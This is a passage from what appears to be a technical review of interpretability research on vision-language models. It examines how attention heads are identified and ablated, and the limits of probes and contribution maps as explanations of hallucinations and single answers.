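Park and colleagues studied the same distinction in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, which are VLMs with 1,152 heads each. Each of their 6,000 test prompts contained five or six photographs separated by unrelated text, and a question about which of four captions described the photograph containing, for example, a zebra. All four captions mentioned a zebra, so the model had to find the right photograph and look at it. The researchers measured every head at the last mention of "zebra" in the prompt.

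Pointer heads are those that attend to the right photograph. For each head, Park and colleagues added up the attention on each photograph and checked whether the right one received the most. The best head in each model succeeded on 87% to 92% of prompts, compared with about 20% for the median head and 18% by chance. They calculated the attention weights from the raw queries and keys, without the adjustment for token position that the models make before the softmax, so the weights only approximate the real attention.

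Head 10 in layer 21 of 36 was the best pointer in all four models that Park and colleagues tested. Lu and colleagues search for perception heads only up to layer 7 or 10, depending on the model. They used different models, but a cut-off that early would exclude the best pointer in all four of Park and colleagues' models.

Writer heads are those whose output can be used to identify the right photograph. To find them, the researchers trained a small retriever for each head. One linear layer transforms the head's output, another transforms the average of a photograph's image tokens, and the retriever picks the photograph whose vector best matches the head's. With 1,200 photographs to choose from, the retrievers for the best heads were right 47% to 60% of the time, compared with 8% to 10% for the median head.

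Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 on both lists. Two unrelated rankings would share about nine, so pointing and writing are related, but more than half of the best pointers were not among the best writers. Training variation doesn't explain the mismatch, because retraining the retrievers gave a top 100 that shared 93 to 96 heads with the original. The larger pool of photographs doesn't explain it either, because when Park and colleagues scored writers only on the photographs in the prompt, the new ranking was still closer to the original writer ranking than to the pointer ranking in every model. In three further VLMs, the two lists shared 31, 40 and 46 heads.

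Among heads that pointed to the right photograph 30% to 40% of the time, the retriever's accuracy was about four times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. This is the study's clearest evidence that attention does not determine what a head passes on.

The heads that qualified only as writers got more useful information from the right photograph's tokens than from text. Park and colleagues split each head's output by source and gave the retriever one part at a time. The part from the right photograph's tokens did about as well as the full output, with an average accuracy of 32% to 34%, while the part from text tokens scored 13% to 19%. Some of the text part's accuracy could come from visual information that earlier heads had copied to text positions, but the text itself could also have helped, because one of the four captions describes the right photograph.

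### Removing each group

To see which heads the models relied on, Park and colleagues used Visual Haystacks, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" with 2 to 50 pictures per prompt. They removed up to 30 heads at a time from one of three groups (both pointer and writer, pointer only, or writer only) by setting the heads' outputs to zero from the first object's name to the end of the prompt. They compared the result with removing the same number of random heads.

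Averaged over the four models, removing heads that were both pointers and writers had the most consistent effect. Removing writer-only heads had almost the same effect as removing random ones. Removing pointer-only heads had an effect in between, which varied by model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it did little more damage than removing random heads. In InternVL3.5-8B, when the prompt had at least five pictures and at least 25 heads were removed, it did at least as much damage as removing heads that were both pointers and writers.

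The results were clearest when the experiment was repeated on another VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. With two pictures per prompt, its normal accuracy was 76.1%. The table shows how many percentage points lower its accuracy was than when random heads were removed.

| Heads removed | Pointer and writer | Pointer only | Writer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 21.3 | 13.2 | 1.7 |

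The comparison slightly favours the shared group in the four main models, because that group includes each model's best pointer and the researchers removed its heads in order of pointing ability. But that advantage can't explain why the models did almost as well without the writer-only heads, even though a retriever could identify the right photograph from those heads' outputs about a third of the time.

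The experiment shows that the models did not need these heads for these questions, even with 30 missing at once. The models may still use the heads when they are present, since other heads may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Park and colleagues' retriever is a probe, a small model trained to extract information from a larger model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the larger model uses it, and some of the success may come from the probe itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check for this, the control task, in which researchers give words random labels. If a probe can learn those too, its high accuracy on the real labels may just mean that it has memorised each word's label.

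A related problem may affect the median head's score of 8% to 10%, where chance was one in 1,200. Park and colleagues read each head at the word "zebra", so a probe that learned only "zebra" could already rule out most of the photographs. When they limited the choice to objects of the same category, chance was 6% to 9%, so the probe may get little more than the name of the animal from a typical head's output. It gets much more from the best heads. Using the top 100, it picked the right object 42% to 48% of the time in that harder test.

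The name "writer" is also a slight overstatement, because the retriever takes the head's output *before* the output projection, which may shrink some directions to almost nothing. The retriever would easily find information in those directions, but the head would add almost none of it to the residual stream.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could read from a token and what affected the model's answer. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it did perfectly, and compared probes with activation patching. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in that token from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse,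 but the same swap could change the answer from one to two.

The second mismatch matters for reading head maps because readers can easily mistake a weak probe result for evidence that a component does nothing. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still collecting partial information from the shapes at that stage. They tested one small model on simple images and regard their explanation as preliminary.

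Probes can also find the parts of a correct answer in a VLM that then answers wrongly. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) trained probes on the vector at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. The probes were better at identifying which candidates belonged in the solution than at predicting whether the model's answer would be right. The paper does not treat this as proof that the model had solved the problem internally, since a probe may detect information that the model fails to use well when it writes its answer. Similarly, if a probe finds "blue" in some head while the model hallucinates "red", this does not show that the model "knew" the bus was blue and a later head overrode it.

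### Three measurements of the same head

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) combined measures of a head's effect, attention and output in a VLM that counts dots. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They made pairs of images that differed only in the number of dots, for example three and five, and scored each head by how much swapping its activation between the two images changed the logits. They describe this patching procedure in the main text but call the scores ablation scores in the caption of their table of top heads. Only 43 of the model's 784 heads scored above their threshold of 0.05.

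They also recorded how much of each head's attention went to the image and used a tool they call HeadLens to turn each head's output into words. HeadLens passes the output through the head's own block of the output projection, then through a linear correction for the layer, and lists the ten words with the highest logits. The table gives the results for five of the 20 most important heads.

| Head | Importance | Attention on image | Correct number in top ten words | Correct number first |
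|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.80 | 3% | 83% | 55% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.72 | 31% | 92% | 77% |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.52 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.39 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Layer 19, head 17 | 0.10 | 94% | 10% | 5% |

The most important head put only 3% of its attention on the image. Che and colleagues call such heads "counting aggregation heads" and think they collect a count that earlier layers have placed in the residual stream. They call heads that attend mostly to the image, such as head 10 in layer 18, "cross-modal routing heads". In the main text, they require a routing head's HeadLens output to contain number words, but in the appendix they say these heads do not directly encode numbers. The appendix description fits the table better. A head that always produced the same number word would score about 10% on images with one to ten dots.

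An experiment on whole layers supports the proposed order. Swapping the vectors at the image tokens changed the answer in layers up to about 15. In later layers, swapping the vector at the last token of the prompt changed it instead, with the largest effect at layer 23. The experiment doesn't show that particular aggregation heads depend on particular routing heads. Testing that would require changing the routing heads and measuring the output of the aggregation heads.

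An older tool, AttentionLens, trains a separate probe for each head. Che and colleagues found that it could recover the model's answer from heads across most of layers 14 to 27, with an average accuracy of 41% over all heads, compared with 16% for HeadLens. They argue that training each probe to match the final answer makes almost every head look meaningful. HeadLens uses the model's own projection and shares one correction across a layer, so only a few heads in layer 26 stand out.

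HeadLens's word lists still need careful reading, because the correction adds a constant vector and so would produce ten words even for a head that output nothing. Some of the labels also rest on very little evidence. Che and colleagues call one head "difficulty-aware" partly because its list includes "unnecessary" for a single dot and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" for many dots. Those words could just as well be a side effect of the translation.

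Their table can also be used to check the labels from the last section, because Ocean-R1, one of the models that Lu and colleagues tested, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL. Under the settings for Ocean-R1, none of the 20 most important counting heads would be labeled a perception head or a reasoning head. All 20 are in layers 16 to 26, which is too late for perception heads, and put at least 1.5% of their attention on the image, which is over the 1% limit for reasoning heads. Fine-tuning may have changed some of these numbers, and the model was prompted to give only a number, without reasoning. Still, counting dots requires a model both to see and to add, and neither label would apply to any of the heads that mattered most.

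## Contribution maps read as explanations of single answers

Lu and colleagues present four cases in which they use contribution maps to explain why a model got a question wrong. Each case includes a question about an image, the original model's answer, the answer of the same model with its perception and reasoning heads amplified, and a map for each answer. In all four, the original answer is faulty and the amplified model's answer is right. The written analyses give no scores for individual heads and do not name the model, so the argument depends on how bright whole groups of layers look.

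### The letter to Brezhnev

The first image shows text that calls on "General Secretary Brezhnev" to come to a gate, open it and tear down a wall. The question is "Is the text in this figure trying to talk to Gorbachev?", and the right answer is no. The wording comes from a speech that US president Ronald Reagan gave in Berlin on June 12, 1987. Reagan was addressing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, but the image replaces Gorbachev's name with that of Leonid Brezhnev, an earlier leader.

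The original model answered yes, although its reasoning starts well, with the points that the passage mentions Brezhnev and that Gorbachev came later. It also includes the false claim that the image misspells Brezhnev's name. The next step is that such an urgent plea would go to someone in power and that Gorbachev was famous for his policy of openness, so it "makes sense" that the message is for him. By the end, the reasoning includes the mention of Brezhnev among its evidence for Gorbachev.

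The amplified model answered no, because the text addresses Brezhnev.

Lu and colleagues classify the original answer as reasoning drift and see no obvious perceptual failure. In their account, the model took the name "Gorbachev" from the question, attached it to the whole message and then collected evidence for that reading. They say the amplified model's map is markedly brighter at the reasoning heads in layers 10 to 23, and that strengthening these heads kept the model correctly tracking who was who.

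Most of this account comes from the model's written reasoning rather than the map. The text shows that the model read the right name but then reasoned to the wrong one. The map adds only that the loss was more sensitive to certain heads in the second run. It has no cells for tokens, so it cannot show that a head connected "Gorbachev" in the question to the message in the image.

The label "reasoning head" doesn't explain why amplifying these heads would favour "Brezhnev" over "Gorbachev". The heads attend almost entirely to text, so they could have helped by copying "Brezhnev" from the model's own reasoning. But "Gorbachev", the wrong name, appeared in both the question and the reasoning, so the heads could just as well have strengthened it instead.

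Another explanation for the error is that the model had learned the famous speech in training and answered from memory. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), one of the benchmarks Lu and colleagues use, tests for this kind of mistake. It has 1,129 questions about 346 images. People edited 181 of the images by hand, altering details such as lettering, colours and objects so that the right answer would change. Guan and colleagues distinguish "language hallucination", in which what the model learned in training overrides the image, from "visual illusion", in which the model misreads the image. The October 2023 version of GPT-4V, the best overall of the 15 models they tested, correctly answered only 38% of the questions about edited images.

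Guan and colleagues tell the two apart with control pairs, asking the same question about the original image and the edited one, or with no image. If the model is right about the original and gives the same answer after the edit, they count the error as language hallucination. A model that failed to notice the edit would also repeat its answer, but with the letter the model did notice the edit, since it wrote out Brezhnev's name.

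The letter needs slightly different controls, because both the question and the speech point to Gorbachev. The table shows what each explanation would predict.

| Version of the prompt | If the name in the question misled the model | If memory of the speech misled it |
|---|---|---|
| Same image, but the question asks about Margaret Thatcher | Yes | No |
| Same question, but Brezhnev's name is in an unfamiliar letter | Yes | No |
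| Same question, with Gorbachev's name restored in the speech | Yes | Yes |

Lu and colleagues report none of these versions. A brighter band in layers 10 to 23 could have come from either cause or both.

The rest of the amplified model's answer is also less sound than its verdict. It states that the image refers to Gorbachev, although only the question does, and it gives nearly the same paragraph twice. Lu and colleagues describe the model's reasoning as a consistent narrative with stable grounding, which is hard to reconcile with this text.

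### Texas, the square root of 2 and the red cube

The second image is an electoral map of the United States with Texas in blue, and the question is whether, based on the map, the Republicans won Texas in 2020. The original model wrote that Texas was red and answered yes, while the amplified model wrote that it was blue and answered no. Lu and colleagues call the original model's error perceptual bias. They say the contribution maps show that amplification reduced "dispersed and unfocused attention" by strengthening both shallow perception heads and deep reasoning heads.

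A contribution map shows how importance is spread across heads. It contains no attention weights, so it cannot show that a head's attention was spread across many parts of the picture. Hundreds of heads could contribute to the answer even if each one attended only to Texas.

Memory is a possible cause here too, because the Republicans did win Texas in 2020. In a similar case, Guan and colleagues swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map, and GPT-4V still gave the correct answer for the real map. An easy check would be to recolour a state whose result few people know, or to use an invented country. If the original model then read the colours correctly, weak perception would be a poor explanation for the Texas error.

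The diagnosis also predicts that amplifying the perception heads alone should correct the answer. Lu and colleagues tested a version of their method that does this, but they report results only for whole benchmarks.

The third question is whether, according to the image, the square root of 2 lies between 1.40 and 1.41. The original model read the value as 1.44. It then concluded that the root is about 1.4 and "is not between 1.0 and 1.1", which is the wrong range. The amplified model gave the value as 1.41421 and answered no, since this is slightly above 1.41. Lu and colleagues attribute the original model's error to both perception and reasoning, and say its map shows limited activation in both kinds of head.

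In this case, memory could explain the *correct* answer, because the square root of 2 is a familiar number and a model could write 1.41421 without reading it from the image. To test this, we could print a false value in the image, such as 1.47, and see which number the amplified model reports.

"Limited activation" is also ambiguous. If the map shows raw scores, they could be low because the model was confident in the word. If it shows each head's share of the whole model's total, the shares add up to 100%, so low shares for perception and reasoning heads would mean that the answer depended mostly on heads outside both categories.

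The last image shows several solid shapes, and the task is to name the shape of the big object that is the same colour as the tiny ball. The right answer is a cube. The original model described a large red sphere and answered "sphere", while the amplified model described a big red cube next to a tiny red sphere.

In their most detailed reading, Lu and colleagues say the original model mixed up colour and shape, which kept it from carrying out three steps: finding the ball, picking out objects of the same colour and choosing the big one. They say that in the amplified model, shallow heads focus on colour and size while deep heads combine the two conditions.

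One number per head cannot support this explanation. A head that carries colour and a head that carries shape could have the same score, and the map doesn't show the order of the steps. The written answer suggests a simpler explanation, in which the model got the colour right, wrongly called the big object a sphere, and then drew the conclusion that followed from that description. To test whether the ball's shape had leaked into the description of the cube, a researcher could replace the ball with a tiny red cylinder, reword the question to match, and see whether the model now reports a large red cylinder. Patching each head's output between the two pictures would then show which heads carried the difference.

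### Why amplified heads look brighter

All four readings compare a map of the original model with a map of the amplified one. Part of the difference comes directly from the amplification, because a gain of 1.3 makes a head's score 30% larger if nothing else changes. On a normalised map, reasoning heads that had 20% of the total importance would rise to $0.26/1.06$, or 24.5%, and every other head would look slightly dimmer. A reader would see reasoning heads taking over from the rest, although the gain alone produces this change.

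In a real model, amplifying early heads alters everything after them, so the heads' outputs and the gradients change as well. Some patterns in the comparison would therefore be informative. In two of Lu and colleagues' three models, reasoning heads get the same gain of 1.3 from layer 3 onwards. If the letter's map brightens mainly in layers 10 to 23, the gain alone doesn't explain why those layers stand out, though they may contain more of the amplified heads. An increase well above 30%, or a brighter cell for an unlabelled head, would also need another explanation. Dividing each amplified head's score by its gain would remove the part of the increase that comes directly from the gain, but the analyses include no mention of this step.

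The same brightening should appear when amplification fails. Ocean-R1 with amplified heads still gets about 46% of HallusionBench questions wrong, which leaves many failures to examine. If the maps for these failures look like the maps for the four successes, brighter reasoning heads can't explain why some answers are corrected and others aren't.

The two models also write different texts, which in the letter case diverge within the first four words. By the time they reach the verdict, one has written several sentences in favour of Gorbachev and the other has twice written that the text addresses Brezhnev. If each map uses its own model's verdict as the target, one shows the heads that affected "Yes" and the other those that affected "No". The models may also differ in confidence, which changes all the raw scores.

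A fair comparison would give both models the same image, question and partial answer. For the Texas case, the partial answer could be the original model's text up to where it names the colour. The target should also be the same, preferably the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "red", which avoids the effect of confidence on the loss. Both maps should use the same normalisation and keep the sign.

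Holding the text fixed leaves out any benefit that amplification had on earlier words. It also works less well for the letter, where the mistake builds up over several sentences, with no single wrong word like "red". For such cases, researchers could sample many complete answers from each model and compare how often each model goes wrong. This would also show whether the original model sometimes gets the question right without amplification.

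### What an inspection of 200 hallucinations leaves out

Lu and colleagues also inspected 200 hallucinations by hand. They attribute roughly 16% to perceptual bias, 20% to reasoning drift and about 10% to both. These causes cover 46% of the cases if the three groups are separate, or 26% if the first two figures already include the 10%. Either way, most of the hallucinations fit neither of the causes that the method is designed to address.

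Lu and colleagues don't describe the remaining cases. They also don't say how they chose the 200, which model produced them, or whether more than one person judged each case. With a sample of this size, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, so the inspection can't show that drift is more common than bias.

A more basic problem is that Lu and colleagues define the categories by the model's attention. Perceptual bias is diffuse attention in shallow layers, and reasoning drift is a failure of attention in deeper ones. Someone who reads a wrong answer can see that the model called a blue state red, but not what happened in its layers. Unless the inspectors also measured attention, the percentages describe only how the mistakes look in the text, so they don't confirm that shallow heads caused one kind and deep heads the other.

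The four published cases are not typical of the 200 either. Two of the four have both causes, compared with about a tenth of the inspected cases, and none comes from the majority that were unexplained.

### Scattered attention and wrong answers

Lu and colleagues describe the original model's attention as dispersed in the Texas case and diffuse in the cube case. If scattered attention explains such errors, it should be more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*.

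For each layer, they averaged the attention of all heads into a single map over the image. They measured how evenly the attention was spread and how many separate clusters it formed. Across 3,090 answers, the correlations with correctness were −0.012 for spread and 0.001 for the number of clusters, both statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Averaging over heads could hide a few informative ones, so Mann and colleagues also analyzed the heads with the largest direct logit contributions separately. Even among these heads, the best combination of attention features explained at most 8% of the variance in correctness in PaliGemma and less than 1% in the other two models.

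They also trained a small network to predict, from the attention maps of all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, whether the model's answer was correct. They scored it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. On POPE, the attention network reached 0.725, while a probe that read the residual stream at a single layer reached 0.956.

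Attention contains some information about correctness, but extracting it took a trained network, and a person looking at a heatmap would be unlikely to see it. The residual stream's advantage also varies by model. The best single-layer probe reached 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but 0.738 for PaliGemma. For LLaVA-1.5, a linear probe on the final state scored 0.620, below the attention network's score.

One of PaliGemma's mistakes is almost the reverse of Lu and colleagues' account. Asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, the model focused its attention in a single tight cluster on the dog but wrongly answered no. Predictions read from its intermediate layers favoured "Yes" at first, but "No" had overtaken it by layer 14. The example has limits, since attention on a dog is not necessarily attention on its collar, and the model gave "No" a probability of only 0.546.

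Mann and colleagues suggest that scattered attention has no consistent meaning because different questions need different kinds of attention. In about 15% of the LLaVA-1.5 failures they examined, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct answers it was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene (such as whether it was a rainy day), for which broad attention is sensible.

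Attention may still be important. Covering the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma, although Mann and colleagues give no figure for covering random patches. The result is also compatible with Peng and colleagues' earlier finding that attention to the *relevant* region was higher for correct answers, because attention can be tightly focused on the wrong region.

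Their analysis of the residual stream raises another problem for head maps. At the layer where each model combined visual information most strongly, MLPs supplied between 48% and 82% of the growth in the correct answer's lead over competing answers. A contribution map has no cells for MLPs. If Lu and colleagues' models work similarly, their maps would omit much of what separates a right answer from a wrong one.

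Mann and colleagues studied models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and measured attention rather than gradient scores. Their results undermine the claim that diffuse attention explains a wrong answer, but they don't show whether scattered *contribution scores* explain one. Testing that would require computing contribution maps for thousands of right and wrong answers and comparing how concentrated the maps are.

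### Heads that predict whether the next words are correct

Some individual heads may be more informative than an average over all of them. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, looked for heads that become active when a model returns to the image in the middle of a long chain of reasoning. (They are not the group that studied attention sinks.) At each new token $t$, they measure the share of attention on the image, $c_t$, and compare it with the average over the previous 16 tokens, $\bar{c}_t$:

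$$z_t = \frac{\max(0,\; c_t - \bar{c}_t)}{\bar{c}_t + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the share has averaged 0.10 and rises to 0.15, $z_t$ is 0.5. If the share stays level or falls, $z_t$ is zero. A high value marks a "revisit", so this measure depends on when the model attends to the image, not on how widely its attention spreads.

Revisits to the image seem to affect the answer. In three VLMs, blocking attention to the image at the strongest revisits lowered accuracy on HallusionBench by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for blocking it at random moments. Adding artificial revisits to failed attempts raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

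The researchers then selected the ten heads in each model that accounted for the most image attention during revisits. They trained linear probes on these heads' outputs to predict whether the next 20 tokens would be correct. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.54 for ten random heads, and no random set exceeded 0.55. *RECAP* therefore provides some evidence that particular heads carry information about upcoming mistakes, even though the overall spread of attention does not.

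This is still weak support for reading a single map. An AUROC of 0.67 means that the probe scores the wrong continuation above the correct one in about a third of comparisons. The probes also use the full outputs of ten heads, which contain far more information than the ten brightness values a map would show. The random heads matched the selected ones only in number, and the selected heads cluster in the middle layers, so part of their advantage could come from depth. The paper also describes Qwen2.5-VL-7B as having 32 layers when it has 28, so the published list of heads is worth checking before reuse.

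Another result comes closer to supporting Lu and colleagues' idea that a good answer depends on a few dominant heads. Before reinforcement learning, the top ten heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B accounted for 34% of the revisit signal. Training that gave extra credit to steps around revisits raised this share to 54%, and accuracy on HallusionBench rose from 60.1% to 66.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share only to 38% and accuracy to 62.8%. Concentration and accuracy rose together, but a comparison of three versions of one model can't show whether concentration caused the gain in accuracy.

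## What happens when heads are switched off, one at a time and in groups

When researchers switch off attention heads and run the model again, the result depends on what they replace each head's output with and how many heads they switch off at once. The number of heads matters especially for contribution maps, because each cell estimates the effect of changing one head while all the others stay on.

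### What to put in the head's place

Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which is the same as closing its gate. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over many prompts. Activation patching, described earlier, replaces it with the head's output on a second prompt. If that prompt is chosen at random, the method is usually called resample ablation.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the margin of "red" over "blue" for a red bus and 1 for a blue one, averaging 2 over equal numbers of each. For a picture of a red bus, zero ablation lowers the margin by 3, mean ablation by 1, and patching in the output for a blue bus by 2. Zero ablation has the largest effect because it also removes what the head adds for a bus of either colour. It can also put later layers in a state that never occurred in training, which is why Kim and colleagues avoid it.

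Masking leaves the head running but stops it from attending to chosen tokens, usually by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The other weights then grow because they still have to add up to one. If a head has 60% of its attention on the image and 40% on text, masking the image makes every text weight 2.5 times as large. The answer could change because the head no longer gets information from the image or because it now copies more from the text. Kim and colleagues leave the image tokens in place but replace their keys and values with averages from 100 photographs, so the head still attends to image tokens but gets no information about the input image.

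*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses another variant, which multiplies one of a head's weight matrices by a small number. Shrinking the value or output matrix removes almost all of the head's output. Shrinking the query or key matrix instead makes the head's attention scores nearly equal, so it outputs roughly an average of the tokens so far.

### Heads that support hallucinated words

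Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, used zero ablation to look for the source of hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked the model to describe 1,500 photographs from COCO, a dataset that labels the objects in each picture, and counted any object missing from the labels as hallucinated. For each component $c$, they averaged how much the probability of the hallucinated words fell when they removed it:

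$$I_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{hallucinated}}\Big[P(y_t) - P_{\text{without }c}(y_t)\Big].$$

Here $m$ is the number of hallucinated words. The text before each word stays fixed, as it does in a contribution map. On average, removing an attention block had 3.5 times as much effect as removing an MLP.

A head that helps with every word would score highly on this measure without being specially connected to hallucination. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a contrastive score, which subtracts the head's effect on correctly named objects. The 20 heads with the highest contrastive scores, which they call hallucination heads, are mostly in the middle and deeper layers.

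They then tested the 20 heads as a group. Whenever a head put more than 40% of its attention on text, they set its text weights to zero and left its image weights alone. On 500 new photographs, the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 51.8% to 29.6%. When they chose the 20 heads without the subtraction, the share fell only to 41.8%. The quality of the descriptions hardly changed on one automatic measure, but human raters scored it slightly lower, at 3.85 out of 5 instead of 3.99.

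The individual effects were tiny. The colour scale on the map of contrastive scores runs from −0.01 to 0.01, or one percentage point of probability in either direction. Scores this small can still rank heads usefully if they are averaged over enough pictures, but a contribution map is based on only one. Rankings from 500 and 1,000 pictures had a correlation of 0.93, and Yang and colleagues took 500 as sufficient.

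The choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference here, since their scores had a rank correlation of 0.96. But these scores are averages over many pictures, so the correlation doesn't show that the two methods would agree on a single answer.

The hallucination heads gave 4.75 times as much attention to text as to the image, compared with 1.35 times for the heads at the other end of the ranking. Yang and colleagues call this a symptom and warn against using it to identify hallucination heads. For example, head 4 in layer 31 also attends mostly to text but has no influence on hallucination. A label based on depth and attention, like "reasoning head", could not distinguish such a head from the harmful ones.

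Larger LLaVA models seemed to have fewer hallucination heads, with 42 in the 7-billion-parameter model, 37 in the 13-billion and 10 in the 34-billion. But the cut-off was a quarter of the highest score in each model, so a single unusually high-scoring head would lower the count even if the others were unchanged.

### CogVision and its functional heads

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, tried to match heads to eight mental functions, such as recognising colours and shapes, recalling facts and doing arithmetic. Their dataset, CogVision, breaks 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 steps and labels each step with one function. For every head and function, they trained a probe to predict from the head's output whether a step required that function. They then assigned each function the 10% of heads with the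 most accurate probes for it.

Each probe received the average output of the head's whole layer along with the output of the head itself, so a head could rank highly because other heads in that layer carried the information.

Jiang and colleagues then removed each function's heads by multiplying their values by 0.001, which they call masking but is close to zero ablation. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing the arithmetic heads reduced accuracy on the arithmetic steps to zero, compared with 65.9% after removing the same number of random heads. Jiang and colleagues found that this caused arithmetic errors but left visual skills largely intact, which suggests that the model lost its arithmetic rather than its ability to give usable answers.

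They also replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from steps that required a different function, taken either from one random step or averaged over all such steps. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy for five of the eight functions, as judged by another language model.

| Function of the replaced heads | Nearly zero | Average from another function | Random step from another function |
|---|---|---|---|
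| Arithmetic | 2.4% | 37.2% | 17.1% |
| Inference | 0.0% | 3.8% | 14.3% |
| Recognising objects and scenes | 16.7% | 17.4% | 20.5% |
| Finding information in text | 63.0% | 35.2% | 35.8% |
| Recalling facts without the image | 57.1% | 10.0% | 12.9% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the methods agree because each one causes substantial damage, but the methods rank two of the functions in opposite order. The arithmetic heads look indispensable, and the fact-recall heads much less so, when their outputs are set near zero. The fact-recall heads look more important than the arithmetic heads when the outputs are replaced with average outputs from another function. One possible reason is that outputs from another function add misleading information to recall, while near-zero outputs do not.

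The results on ordinary benchmarks were much less consistent. The researchers removed the object-recognition heads and tested the models on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge. They also removed the arithmetic heads and tested the models on Clevr-Math, which has arithmetic questions about pictures of simple shapes.

| Model | OK-VQA, before and after | Clevr-Math, before and after |
|---|---|---|
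| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7 | 94 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55 | 70 → 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44 | 20 → 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53 | 93 → 13 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 21 → 18 | 14 → 14 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 20 → 21 | 14 → 13 |

Only three of the twelve scores fell by more than 11 points, two did not change and three rose, although Jiang and colleagues describe this as a significant drop across all models. The Gemma models scored so low on Clevr-Math to begin with that their scores could not fall much further. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B had room to fall on OK-VQA, and removing a tenth of its heads left its score at 55.

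Another experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-3B raises doubts about how specific the heads are. Jiang and colleagues selected steps that the model had answered correctly, then removed the heads for one of the more basic functions. Accuracy on arithmetic fell to between 17% and 50%, depending on which of five functions they targeted. They see this as evidence of a hierarchy in which arithmetic depends on perception and recall. However, many of the removed heads may instead do general work that every function needs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 18% of the functional heads served more than one function.

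### Two heads that can each do the whole job

A score that stays at 55 might mean that the removed heads were irrelevant, or that the remaining heads could do the same work. A small example shows how easily single-head tests miss the second case. Let the margin of "red" over "blue" be

$$z = 4\min(1,\; g_1 + g_2).$$

Each head can supply the full margin of 4 by itself, and having both adds nothing.

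| Heads running | Margin $z$ | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 5 |
| Head 1 only | 4 | 3 |
| Head 2 only | 4 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

With both heads on, turning up either gate doesn't change the margin, so both gradients are zero and both cells on a contribution map are dark. Removing one head leaves the margin at 4, but removing both reduces it to 0. A reader of the map, or of a full set of single-head ablations, would conclude that two heads responsible for the entire margin had no effect.

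Fitting a linear model to all four combinations does better. The best fit is $z \approx 1 + 2g_1 + 2g_2$, so each head gets a score of 2, the same score that integrated gradients and Shapley values give. But the fit explains only two-thirds of the variation in $z$ ($R^2 = 0.67$), and no actual removal changes the margin by 2. Removing a head changes the margin by 0 if the other head is running and by 4 if it is off.

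Real models have a similar gap between single and group effects. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies conflicts between a picture and what a model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, it identifies 21 heads that promote the learned answer. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the prediction, no single head's removal changed it. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

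This gap can arise without redundancy. Suppose the margin is 3 and five heads each contribute 1 to it. Removing one head leaves the prediction unchanged and removing four reverses it, even though each removal lowers the margin by the same amount. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* contains some evidence for this simpler explanation, because individual removals still reduced the learned answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7. Measuring the margin is therefore better than counting changed answers, which would miss these effects. But it would not have helped with the two redundant heads above, because removing either one alone leaves the margin unchanged.

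### Self-repair

In the example, neither head changes when the other is removed. In language models, however, removing one component can change what others do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a text-only model with 7 billion parameters as it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with outputs from 15 other prompts and measured every layer's direct logit contribution before and after.

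In one case, McGrath and colleagues removed layer 18, and layer 20 then contributed much more to the right answer than it normally did. Some late MLPs that usually lower the answer's logit also lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the removal. The researchers were surprised to find any compensation because they had trained the model without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a model during training and could lead the model to develop backup components.

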